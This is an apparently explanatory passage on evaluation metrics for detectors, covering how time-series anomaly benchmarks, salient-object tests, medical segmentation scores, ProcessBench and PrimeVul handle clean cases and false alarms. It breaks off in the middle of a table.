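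Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Position* with other baselines, such as the distance from a point to the nearest normal one. These often matched or beat the deep detectors, and simple linear models trained to copy the deep detectors did about as well as the originals. The results may reflect the datasets as much as deep learning. Kim and colleagues note that sudden spikes and drops are the most common anomalies in these datasets, and finding a spike takes little training.

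Sehili and Zhang ran Anomaly Transformer, a deep-learning detector whose creators had tested it only with point adjustment, on the SWaT data, where it got an adjusted score of 0.97. It flagged 4,097 points at nearly regular intervals, about one every 110 seconds for five days, and so hit all 35 anomalies at least once. Only 473 of the flagged points, or 11.5%, lay inside an anomaly, compared with 12% of all points. The detector thus chose points no better than chance, and it would have given an operator about 725 false alarms a day. An untrained version got essentially the same score.

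### Requiring more of the stretch

Kim and colleagues proposed a correction called *PA%K*, which applies point adjustment to an anomalous stretch only if the detector flagged more than K% of it. At K = 0 this is ordinary point adjustment, and at K = 100 it is plain F1. They suggest computing F1 for every K and taking the area under the curve. On SWaT, a trained network got 0.88 by this measure, and random anomaly scores got 0.41.

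PA%K works against sparse random alarms, but a random detector can get around it by flagging more points. In the worked example with K = 20, a detector that flags 1% of points at random would almost never cover a fifth of an anomalous stretch, while one that flags a quarter of them gets credit for practically every anomaly. The second detector scores about 0.30 despite raising nearly 24,000 false alarms, compared with only 0.10 for flagging every point.

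PA%K also stops giving full credit to a detector that catches an anomaly with a single alarm, which was the purpose of point adjustment. A detector that raises one alarm at the start of each of the ten anomalies and is otherwise silent does nearly everything an operator could want. At K = 20, however, none of the anomalies qualifies for adjustment, so the detector finds 10 points out of 5,000 and scores 0.004. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of K to the user and offer PA%K as an addition to existing measures, not a replacement.

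### Faults in the test data

Wu and Keogh (2020) argue in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that a better scoring rule would not have fixed the benchmarks themselves. They examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and the software company Numenta, along with a set of server recordings, and recommended abandoning all four.

Many of the anomalies were trivial to find. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with a single line of code, usually one that flags a point if the jump from its neighbour is unusually large. They chose the settings for each series separately, using its labels. Their result shows that the anomalies stand out, but not that one line of code would find them in new data.

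Anomalies were also far too common. In some NASA series, one continuous anomaly made up more than half the test data. Other anomalies clustered at the end of the recording, probably because many machines stop producing data once they fail. A detector that always flagged the last point would therefore have had a good chance of being right.

Labelling errors most directly affect the count of false alarms. Numenta's series of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, among them Independence Day and a large street protest. Each of those days would have counted as a false alarm if a detector had flagged it. In one NASA series, a reading freezes three times, but only one is labelled as an anomaly.

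Sehili and Zhang accept most of this criticism but defend a high density of anomalies in test data. Real anomalies are too rare for anyone to collect enough to test a detector reliably, so the builders of datasets such as SWaT caused faults on purpose. That is a fair reason to have many anomalies, as long as nobody treats the resulting precision or F1 as a forecast for a working plant.

### One anomaly in every series

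Wu and Keogh also built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each of its 250 series has exactly one anomaly, which they argued is the ideal number for a test series. Some of the anomalies are natural, and a second recording confirms them. For example, an odd pulse reading coincides with an abnormal heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. In other series, they inserted a plausible anomaly into clean data, such as a single left-foot step in a recording of a limping person's right foot.

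Users of the archive know that each series has one anomaly, so a detector only has to give the most likely location. Its score is the share of series in which it is right, which removes the need for a threshold, F1 or point adjustment. A random guess rarely succeeds, because the median share of anomalous points is only 0.34%, according to *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026).

But the archive tests only where the anomaly is, not whether there is one. Prevalence is 0.34% if each point counts as a case, but 100% if each series does. A detector that always flags its highest-scoring point could get every series in the archive right, yet it would raise a false alarm on every anomaly-free series. Wu and Keogh acknowledged that the simplification ignores specificity, "which can and should be evaluated separately", but the archive has no anomaly-free series on which to evaluate it.

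In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos objected to the archive for the opposite reason. They argued that almost all real recordings have several anomalies, and that labelling only the most prominent one leaves others unmarked. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, which they selected with the help of human annotators and existing detectors. It corrects many faulty labels and allows several anomalies per series, but neither change tests whether a detector raises no alarms when nothing is wrong.

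### What the newer measures charge for a false alarm

Several measures now compete to replace point adjustment. They differ mainly in what they count as one success and one mistake.

*Event-based* measures count each anomaly once, however long it lasts. In Sehili and Zhang's version, the hit rate is the share of anomalies in which the detector flagged at least one point, and a false alarm is an unbroken run of flagged points that overlaps no anomaly. These definitions alone would give a perfect score to a detector that flagged the whole series, because its single run overlaps every anomaly. Sehili and Zhang therefore multiply precision by the share of clean points left unflagged, which reduces that detector's score to zero.

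*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) defines *range-based* measures, which also work with stretches but give credit for overlap as well. Precision is the average of how well each reported stretch matches a real anomaly. A reported stretch that matches nothing contributes zero, regardless of its length.

*VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes the *volume under the surface*, a measure that needs no threshold. It adds a buffer on each side of every anomaly, where an alarm earns partial credit that falls from 1 at the edge of the anomaly to about 0.71 at the far end of the buffer. For each buffer length from zero up to a maximum, the evaluator computes the area under the precision-recall curve, with a deduction for anomalies the detector missed altogether. VUS-PR is the average of these areas, and VUS-ROC is computed the same way from the ROC curve.

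To compare them, suppose that a detector flags all ten anomalies in full in the same series of 100,000 points, but also 100 clean points. Those points might form one long false alarm or 100 separate ones.

| Measure | One false alarm of 100 points | 100 false alarms of one point | Series with no anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or point-adjusted F1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Precision 0 after any alarm; hit rate undefined |
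| Event-based F1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | Precision 0 after any alarm; hit rate undefined |
| Range-based F1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | Precision 0 after any alarm; hit rate undefined |
| VUS-PR | About 0.98 | About 0.98 | Undefined |
| False-alarm rate per point | 0.1% | 0.1% | Share of points flagged |
| Number of false alarms | 1 | 100 | Number of alarms |

An operator would much prefer the detector in the first column of scores, which sends one engineer on one wasted trip. The event-based and range-based measures reflect this, but VUS-PR barely distinguishes the two detectors because it counts flagged points. *DQE* (2026) proposes another measure and likewise criticizes many existing ones for ignoring how often false alarms occur.

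The newer measures are no more useful than F1 on a series with no anomalies. Precision, when it can be computed, is zero whether the detector raises one false alarm or a thousand, so only the false-alarm rate and the number of alarms distinguish these cases.

Evaluators could report both figures without collecting new data. SWaT, for example, begins with seven days of normal operation, which researchers use to train their detectors. Holding back one of those days would give them 86,400 clean points for counting false alarms.

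### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Liu and Paparrizos compared ten measures on small synthetic examples, including a random score, which should come out near the bottom.

| Measure | Score for random numbers |
|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.73 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.72 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.70 |
| Event-based F1 | 0.21 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.16 |
| Plain F1 | 0.12 |
| VUS-PR | 0.09 |

Affiliation F1 gives credit according to how close in time an alarm is to the nearest anomaly, but it gives so much credit that most detectors get similar scores. Liu and Paparrizos recommended VUS-PR, whose scores changed little when they shifted the labels slightly in time. They ranked 40 detectors by average VUS-PR, and statistical methods took more than half of the top twelve places on single-sensor series. Paparrizos helped invent VUS-PR, so an outside check was desirable.

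In July 2026, Lyu compared random and other uninformative scores with the best of six real detectors on each series, and measured how often the uninformative score reached at least 90% of the best detector's result. In a single attempt, this was rare under all the replacement measures. On the UCR archive, it happened in 11% of series with affiliation F1, 4% with VUS-ROC and 2% with VUS-PR.

When Lyu kept only the best of 41 attempts, the shares rose to 98% for affiliation F1 and 60% for VUS-ROC, but only to 8% for VUS-PR. A researcher might do the same by trying many random seeds and reporting only the best one. The share rose more for VUS-ROC than for VUS-PR because an uninformative detector's AUROC varies widely around 0.5 when a series has only one anomaly, so some attempts score well by chance. Its average precision stays close to the prevalence, so chance can raise it only a little.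 However, the VUS-PR share reached 25% on the Numenta data.

VUS-PR also makes it easier for a random alarm to earn credit as buffers get longer, a weakness its own developers have since reported. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a detector that outputs random scores averaged 0.03 on TSB-AD with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. Their proposed replacement, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly by comparing the detector being evaluated with chance, and it gave the random detector 0.04.

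Point adjustment was still common in 2024, when Liu and Paparrizos, and separately Sarfraz and colleagues, complained that new papers used it. Some recent work has dropped it. *RATFM* (2025) reports plain F1, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR and explicitly rejects adjusted F1. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD with four measures that need no threshold, and *SCAN* (2026) sets out both forms of VUS. Sylligardos and colleagues call VUS a de facto choice in the field. That seems right for papers that follow TSB-AD, but these few examples don't show how many researchers still adjust their scores.

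## Images with nothing to find

Every series in the UCR archive contains an anomaly, so a detector tested on it only has to find where the anomaly is. Computer-vision researchers long assumed, similarly, that every photograph contains an object that stands out. *Salient object detection* is the task of finding the object that stands out most, such as a dog on a lawn, and tracing its outline. Image-resizing and image-search software uses it to decide which part of a picture matters.

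A program for this task, usually called a model, produces a *saliency map*. This is a grey image the same size as the photograph, in which brighter pixels are more likely to belong to the object. Evaluators compare the map with a hand-drawn mask that shows the object in white and everything else in black.

Most early test sets contained only pictures with at least one salient object. Dataset builders discarded pictures without one, such as a close-up of gravel, because annotators had nothing to outline. Such a picture is *blank* in the sense that its mask is entirely black, even if the picture itself is full of detail. It is a clean case, so the detector should output a black map.

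### Models that always find something

Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Salient Object Detection*, compared 41 models on seven datasets. Twenty-nine were built to detect salient objects, and most of the others predict where people will look. For every picture, one baseline returned the average of all the hand-drawn masks in the dataset, typically a bright patch near the centre. By one common score, this fixed map beat 11 of the 29 salient-object models on one dataset and 8 on another. It beat none of them on a dataset whose pictures usually have two objects near opposite edges.

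The baseline could do this only because every picture had an object, often in the middle. The purpose-built models were also designed on the assumption that an object was present. Borji and colleagues ran three of the best on images where no object stood out, some of them cluttered scenes and some plain textures. All three often highlighted regions anyway, even in regular textures. Most such models rely on contrast, and cluttered backgrounds have plenty of it. The top six also treated the narrow border of a picture as background, which makes anything different in the interior look like an object.

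The evidence is a few example maps, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. Borji and colleagues called scoring models on blank images an open problem. They also noted that people's eyes still settle somewhere on a texture, so marking part of a blank image is not a mistake for a model that predicts gaze.

### Scores that fail on a blank mask

Each pixel counts as a case here, so the hit rate is undefined for an image with no object pixels. Evaluators therefore cannot draw a precision-recall or ROC curve for that image.

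*Mean absolute error* seems to avoid the problem. It is the average absolute difference between the map and the mask over all pixels, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. On a blank image the mask is 0 everywhere, so the error is the average brightness of the map, and a black map gets a perfect 0.

Borji and colleagues found this measure uninformative too, because most models stretch each map to the full range of brightness as a last step. A raw score $s$ becomes

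$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in that picture. However faint the map was, its brightest pixel is now fully white. Suppose that two models produce the following maps for the same blank image.

| Raw map | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
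| 0.9 on a tenth of the pixels, 0 on the rest | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The model with the faint map correctly finds almost nothing, while the other model wrongly detects an object with high confidence. The faint map's error is one ninth of the other map's before rescaling, but five times higher than the other map's afterward. A map with the same score everywhere can't be rescaled, because the formula would divide by zero.

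Rescaling does little harm on pictures that contain an object, since a good model's map already runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Researchers who tested only on such pictures had no reason to notice the problem.

### A test set that is half blank

*Salient Objects in Clutter* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) introduces SOC, a dataset of 6,000 images, half of which have a salient object. Of the 3,000 without one, 783 are textures and the rest are realistic scenes such as skies, crowds and shops. The crowds and shops are hard negatives because they are full of objects but none stands out. An earlier collection of about 6,000 background images was mostly pure textures, which Fan and colleagues thought too simple to represent real scenes.

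For the other half of SOC, five viewers drew boxes around whatever they thought was salient, and the team kept a picture only if at least three boxed the same object. This makes the masks reliable but leaves out pictures on which the viewers disagreed. Those are probably the hardest for a model that has to decide whether to mark anything.

Fan and colleagues tested sixteen neural-network models on SOC using the *F-measure*, a version of F1 computed over pixels that gives precision more weight than the hit rate. Leading models scored above 0.9 on most existing datasets, but none reached 0.45 on SOC. Fan and colleagues concluded that the models were far from satisfactory in everyday scenes.

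Part of this fall may be an artefact of the scoring. Fan and colleagues say that every map, whether black or white, gets an F-measure of 0 on a blank image, and that the measure is therefore unsuitable for such images. But the overall scores they report are averages over the whole test set, which is a fifth of SOC, or 1,200 images. If half of those are blank, a perfect model would score 1 on 600 images and 0 on the other 600, for an average of 0.5.

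This is an inference from the published averages, and Fan and colleagues do not draw it. If it is right, doubling a model's average gives its F-measure on the pictures that have an object. The best model, RFCN, would rise from 0.435 to 0.87, just below the 0.9 of the older datasets. The median model would rise from 0.34 to 0.68, so it still scored lower on SOC's pictures with an object than on the older datasets, but the zeros would account for more than half of the drop in its average.

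The averages also don't reflect false marks on blank images, which cannot change a model's F-measure. Fan and colleagues report another score, the *S-measure*, which compares the structure of the map with that of the mask, for both the whole test set and the images with objects. The score on blank images can be calculated from these two, again assuming an even split.

| Model | F-measure, all images | S-measure, all images | S-measure, images with objects | S-measure, blank images (inferred) |
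|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFCN | 0.435 | 0.814 | 0.709 | 0.92 |
| MSR | 0.380 | 0.819 | 0.748 | 0.89 |
| NLDF | 0.352 | 0.818 | 0.714 | 0.92 |
| IMC | 0.352 | 0.664 | 0.679 | 0.65 |
| UCF | 0.333 | 0.657 | 0.678 | 0.64 |

NLDF and IMC have the same F-measure, but IMC seems to do much worse on blank images. Its mean absolute error over the whole set is more than twice NLDF's, at 0.269 against 0.104. Adding blank images to the pictures with objects raised the S-measure of fourteen of the sixteen models, so the test looked easier for most models by that measure, but much harder by the F-measure.

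### The Dice score on a healthy scan

Blank images are even more common in medicine, for example in breast-cancer screening. Medical *segmentation* means marking every pixel of a picture, or every *voxel* (a small block of volume) of a three-dimensional scan, that belongs to a structure such as a tumour. The usual score is the *Dice score*. If $G$ is the set of voxels in the experts' reference mask and $P$ is the set the model marked, then

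$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}.$$

The Dice score is F1 computed over voxels. If a tumour is 10 ml and the model marks 10 ml, of which 8 ml lie inside the tumour, the Dice score is 0.8.

On a healthy scan the reference mask is empty, so Dice has the same problem as F1. It is 0 if the model marks anything, whether one voxel or half the brain, and undefined if the model correctly marks nothing. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that a mistake on a healthy patient can lead to unnecessary treatment.

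Evaluators therefore need a rule for scoring healthy scans, and their choice can change which model ranks first. For example, 90 of the 100 scans in a test set might be healthy, while the other 10 each show a 10 ml tumour. A *silent* model never marks anything. A *cautious* model has a Dice score of 0.80 on every tumour scan and falsely marks 1 ml on 18 of the healthy scans. An *eager* model has a Dice score of 0.85 on every tumour scan but falsely marks 1 ml on all 90 healthy scans. The cautious and eager models both mark 10 ml on every tumour scan.

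| Rule for healthy scans | Silent | Cautious | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the model marks nothing, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Skip all healthy scans | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Skip healthy scans only if the model marks nothing | 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pool the voxels of all scans | 0 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Giving a full score for leaving a healthy scan blank puts the silent model first. The cautious model would have to make false marks on fewer than 8 of the 90 healthy scans to beat it. Accuracy favours a silent detector in the same way. The rule also makes the average depend mostly on the healthy scans, so the average is a poor measure of how well a model outlines tumours.

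If the scoring skips healthy scans, the model that made a false mark on every one of them ranks first, because none of those marks affects its score. Removing healthy patients from the test set beforehand has the same effect.

If evaluators skip a healthy scan only when the model marks nothing, false marks count but correctly leaving a scan blank earns no credit. The models are then scored on different numbers of scans: 10 for the silent model, 28 for the cautious one and 100 for the eager one. Some software instead returns 0 for a correct blank, which limits a perfect model to 0.10 here. The same effect probably halved the F-measures on SOC.

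Pooling treats the whole test set as one scan. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, does this by default. False marks count under this rule, but only by volume, so one false mark of 90 ml lowers the score as much as 90 marks of 1 ml on 90 different people. Large tumours also dominate the score. If one patient has a tumour of 91 ml and nine others have tumours of 1 ml each, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the rest has a pooled Dice score of 0.95.

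### Rules in recent benchmarks

Practice is still divided. *MeshMetrics* (2025), a software tool for scoring segmentation, gives the best possible value when both masks are empty and the worst when only one is. According to its documentation, many empty masks can saturate the average, so the program flags these cases to let users report them separately.

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), a benchmark for training models on imperfect labels, uses different rules for empty masks in two metrics. For the Dice score, it skips a structure that is absent from both masks and gives 0 if only one mask contains it. For HD95, a measure of the distance between the two outlines where lower is better, it gives a perfect 0 if both masks are empty and a fixed penalty of 1,000 if only one is.

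These rules give contradictory rankings on the 100 scans. The silent model comes last of the three by Dice, with the worst possible score, but first by distance. Its average distance is 100, because it receives the penalty on 10 scans. The cautious model receives it on 18, so its average distance is at least 180.

*CADS* (2025), a large collection of CT scans with outlined organs, has a different problem with nearly empty masks, since a chest scan may include only a thin slice of the liver. It gives a Dice score of 0 when a model misses a structure completely, and it excludes any structure whose visible volume is less than 10% of the median for that organ. This avoids low scores on slivers, but it also means that whatever a model marks there has no effect on its score.

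Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) write in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* that most new AI methods in medicine never reach clinical practice, largely because of poor validation.

### False-positive volume in the autoPET challenge

The autoPET challenge is a contest to outline cancer lesions on whole-body scans. Before the scan, the patient receives a radioactive tracer that collects in tumours and in some healthy organs, such as the bladder. Even a healthy patient's scan therefore has bright spots that a model might wrongly mark as lesions.

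*AutoPET Challenge III* (2024), which describes an entry to the contest, lists the three scores that the organisers used. They are the Dice score, the *false-positive volume* (the total volume of marked regions that do not touch any true lesion) and the *false-negative volume* (the total volume of true lesions that no mark touches). The organisers ranked the entries on each score and combined the ranks, with a weight of one half for Dice and one quarter for each volume.

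Under the challenge's 2023 rules, scans without lesions were scored only on false-positive and false-negative volumes, not on the Dice score. *Evaluation on healthy patients* (andreyjanzenx, 2023), a question on the challenge's forum, pointed out that the false-negative volume is always zero on these scans because there is no lesion to miss. Only the false-positive volume can therefore distinguish between models on these scans.

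False-positive volume works better than Dice here because it is defined on a healthy scan and grows with the size of the mistake. But ranking models by it discards much of that information. Suppose the silent, cautious and eager models were the only entries, and tied models share the better rank.

| Model | Dice, tumour scans only | Mean false-positive volume | Mean false-negative volume | Weighted rank |
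|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 ml | 1 ml | 2.50 |
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.18 ml | 0 ml | 1.75 |
| Eager | 0.85 | 0.90 ml | 0 ml | 1.50 |

The eager model wins because Dice has twice the weight of false-positive volume. Its 0.05 lead in Dice moves it up one place, and its five times larger false-positive volume moves it down one. It would rank the same even if its false marks were a hundred times larger. The volume also doesn't show how many people are affected, since a mean of 0.90 ml could come from false marks in 90 healthy patients or in one.

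### Scoring presence and outline separately

These rules cause problems because they use one number for two questions: whether the scan shows a lesion and how well the model outlined it. *Metrics reloaded* treats these as separate problems. Deciding whether a whole image shows a disease is *image-level classification*, which can be scored with the usual hit rate and false-alarm rate, while outlining the lesion is *segmentation*. If a doctor needs both answers, the guide recommends choosing measures for each question separately.

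*USE-Evaluator* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) does this with CT scans of the brain. Three neuroradiologists outlined the damage on 200 scans of stroke patients, and the researchers combined the outlines by majority vote for each voxel. They then added 156 scans of people with suspected strokes whose later MRI scans showed none. These are realistic clean cases because doctors see such patients in the same circumstances as patients with strokes.

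In this setting, correctly marking nothing is useful in itself. If neither the experts nor the model can see damage in the first hours after a stroke, that is a reason to go ahead with treatment to remove the clot.

The software from Ostmeier and colleagues sets a minimum volume, 1 ml for the brain scans. A lesion or mark below that size counts as absent. The program scores every scan for presence, but it scores the outline only if both the lesion and the mark reach the minimum. By this definition, 192 of the 356 scans were clean, including 36 from stroke patients with little or no visible damage.

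A second model, tested the same way, outlined one part of brain tumours on MRI scans. All 345 patients had a tumour, so a scan counted as clean if it contained less than 1 ml of that part.

| | Stroke damage on CT | Part of a brain tumour on MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cases | 192 of 356 | 36 of 345 |
| Median Dice score | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hit rate | 67% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 47% |

The models have similar Dice scores but make opposite mistakes. The stroke model misses a third of the visible strokes and rarely raises a false alarm. The tumour model misses few tumours but marks one in nearly half of the clean cases. If 10% of scans were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 79% for the stroke model and 18% for the tumour model. The tumour model's false-alarm rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction because there were few clean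 cases.

Because of the minimum volume, a false mark of 0.9 ml counts as no mark, so a model could make one on every healthy scan without affecting its false-alarm rate. The program also leaves missed strokes out of the Dice score, so a model that marks only the obvious strokes can still score well. Evaluators need to report the hit rate alongside the Dice score.

Some cases labeled clean may also have something wrong with them. Ostmeier and colleagues show a scan that the model marked but none of the experts did, and on closer inspection they found an ambiguous lesion there. A false-alarm rate computed from such scans partly reflects how cautious the experts were about marking lesions.

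### False marks per image

A scan can contain several lesions, and a model can find some of them while also marking healthy tissue elsewhere, so evaluators want to count lesions and marks rather than whole scans. But they can't compute an ordinary false-alarm rate, because nobody can count the places in a scan where a model could have made a mark and did not. *Metrics reloaded* notes that this makes many of the usual measures unusable for scoring object detection.

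The standard solution is to divide the number of false marks by the number of images. A *free-response curve* plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per image as the threshold falls. Suppose a model scores each of its marks, and 100 scans contain ten lesions.

| Threshold | Lesions found | False marks | False marks per scan | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 55% |
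| 0.7 | 8 of 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 8% |

Healthy scans need no special rule in this scheme, because they add no lesions to the count and every false mark on them counts. Reinke and colleagues nevertheless list empty masks as a possible pitfall for free-response curves. The hit rate for a single healthy scan is zero divided by zero, so evaluators need to count hits over the whole test set instead of averaging the hit rates of individual scans.

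The number of false marks per scan also helps a hospital plan. If false marks are equally common on healthy and diseased scans, this number stays the same when disease becomes rarer. At a threshold of 0.7, a hospital with 1,000 scans and ten lesions should expect about 200 false marks, which it can compare with the number of alarms it can handle. Precision would fall from 29% to 4%.

The average number of false marks per scan does not show how the marks are distributed. Twenty false marks could all be on one scan or spread across twenty, so evaluators should also report the share of healthy scans with at least one false mark. The average's reliability also depends on the sample of healthy scans. If every patient in the test set has a lesion, all the false marks come from diseased patients, whose scans may contain other abnormal tissue.

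The unit used to count false marks matters here, as it did for network traffic. One worked example in *Metrics reloaded* is a model that looks for polyps, small growths in the bowel, during a video examination. The guide recommends a free-response curve, along with the number of false marks at the threshold where the model finds 98% of polyps. It counts false marks per patient, not per video frame, because that is what matters to the doctor. At 25 frames a second, a 20-minute examination has 30,000 frames, so a model with only one false mark per 1,000 frames would make 30 false marks per patient.

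## Language models that look for mistakes in reasoning and code

A language model that checks a worked solution to a maths problem, like a model that reads a scan, has to determine whether anything is wrong and, if so, where. Developers use such checkers to train and supervise other models, and programmers use similar models to look for security flaws. The clean cases here are correct solutions and safe code.

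### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, each split into steps. A checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Later mistakes don't count, because it is often unclear whether a step is wrong when it follows correctly from an earlier error.

Twelve language models wrote the solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics then checked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more checkers and kept the solution only if three people gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of solutions this way, so the test probably leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to judge.

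Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions on which the checker names the right step, and $c$ the share of correct solutions that it passes as correct. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

A checker that reports a mistake in every solution has $c = 0$, so it scores zero however well it locates the real mistakes. A checker that never reports one has $a = 0$ and also scores zero. A plain average would give the second checker 0.5 and could give the first nearly as much.

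Zheng and colleagues call this score F1. Unlike the usual F1, it counts clean cases correctly left alone, through $c$, and doesn't change with prevalence.

However, a checker with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms. The three imaginary checkers below all score 0.85. Precision here counts an alarm as true if the case contains a mistake, even if the checker named the wrong step.

| Right on flawed solutions | Right on correct solutions | Score | Precision on ProcessBench | Precision if 2% are flawed |
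|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.85 | 89% | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.85 | 94% | 14% |
| 75% | 98% | 0.85 | 99% | 43% |

The harmonic mean treats the two accuracies alike, although accuracy on correct solutions matters far more when mistakes are rare.

All three checkers look precise on ProcessBench because 65% of its solutions are flawed. Zheng and colleagues tried to balance the benchmark by choosing equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but many solutions with right answers had faulty reasoning. The share was 3.5% in the school arithmetic set and 52% in the hardest Olympiad set. Because of this difference, a teacher who used the first checker only on solutions with right answers would get a precision of 14% on the arithmetic problems and 83% on the Olympiad problems.

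### Results on ProcessBench

OpenAI's o1-mini did best in the original test, averaging 0.88 over the four problem sets. QwQ-32B-Preview, the best model with openly available weights, scored 0.72, and GPT-4o scored 0.62. *Process reward models*, which developers train specifically to judge steps, did worse than the best general models. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, fell from 0.71 on school arithmetic to 0.21 on the hardest set. Part of that fall may come from its threshold, which Zheng and colleagues chose to maximize its score on the arithmetic.

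Those models are from 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark and its score. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used both to test a new way of training step-checkers. The new method beat ordinary supervised training on the same setup by 9.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step-by-step labels, had the best overall result. A model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

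When a checker makes very few mistakes, the size of the test set limits how precisely its false-alarm rate can be measured. ProcessBench has 1,179 correct solutions. A checker that accepted all of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, since a checker with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on that many correct solutions. If one solution in a thousand were flawed, its precision could be as low as 28%.

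The labels may also be wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, especially for the Olympiad problems. A strong checker that flags a "correct" solution may have found a mistake that three mathematicians missed, but that flag would count as a false alarm.

### Vulnerable code and its repaired twin

A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Researchers have often tested whether models can detect vulnerabilities in single functions, the named blocks of code that make up larger programs. Ding, Fu and colleagues found serious faults in the datasets for this task and built a replacement called PrimeVul (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024).

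Most of the earlier datasets used automatic labels. Their builders collected *commits* (recorded changes to a program) that fixed a known vulnerability, and labelled every function those commits changed as vulnerable. But programmers who fix a vulnerability often also change the surrounding code, for example to adjust its spacing or to call the repaired function in a new way.

Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable, and also drew on an earlier check of the same kind. In BigVul, a popular dataset, only 25% of these labels were right. The figure for CodeXGLUE was 24%, although people had helped to label it. The most accurate automatically labelled dataset reached 60%. SVEN, which experts had labelled by hand, reached 94% but had only about 1,600 functions. If a detector correctly ignored the harmless functions that BigVul labels vulnerable, each one would be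 counted as a miss.

Information from the test sets also leaked into the training data. In one dataset, 19% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had exact copies in the training set. Most dataset builders split their data at random, so a model could be trained on the repaired version of a function and then tested on the older, vulnerable version. BigVul also contained some identical functions with opposite labels.

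PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability identifies that function. Manual checks found 86% of labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 other functions. Models are trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable.

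### A cap on false alarms

Ding and colleagues argued that accuracy and F1 don't show what programmers care about, which is how many vulnerabilities a tool catches without raising too many false alarms. They proposed setting the detector's threshold so that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.5%, then reporting the share of vulnerabilities it misses. A detector that never raises an alarm gets the worst possible score, 100%.

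On the PrimeVul test set, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means 126 false alarms. At that rate, a detector that found all 695 vulnerable functions would have a precision of 85%, and one that found a tenth of them would have a precision of about 36%. If only one function in a thousand were vulnerable, even a detector that found every vulnerable function would have a precision of 17%. The right cap on the false-alarm rate therefore depends on how common vulnerable functions are, and Ding and colleagues let users change it.

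Another problem with the cap is that the manual checks covered only functions labelled vulnerable, so nobody knows how many of the "safe" ones contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. If 1% of them did, a perfect detector would exceed the 0.5% cap by flagging them.

StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, shows how far results fell.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Miss rate at the cap |
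|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 0.68 | 69% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 0.03 | 97% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 0.18 | 90% |

The drop in F1 from 0.68 to 0.03 somewhat overstates the change, because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul and F1 falls with prevalence. The miss rate doesn't depend on prevalence, and it also became much worse. Even on BigVul, where F1 was 0.68, the model missed more than two thirds of the vulnerable functions at the cap.

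A worse detector can have higher accuracy when most cases have nothing wrong with them. A detector that calls every function in the PrimeVul test set safe finds no vulnerabilities, yet its accuracy is 97.3%. None of the five models that Ding and colleagues trained reached that accuracy on PrimeVul, whichever dataset they used for training.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two share at least 80% of their text, so the repaired version is a hard negative. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and not the repaired one. Test sets for monitors of language models use pairs for a similar reason.

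The pair results also reveal each detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. GPT-4 answered after writing out its reasoning.

| Outcome on test pairs | StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
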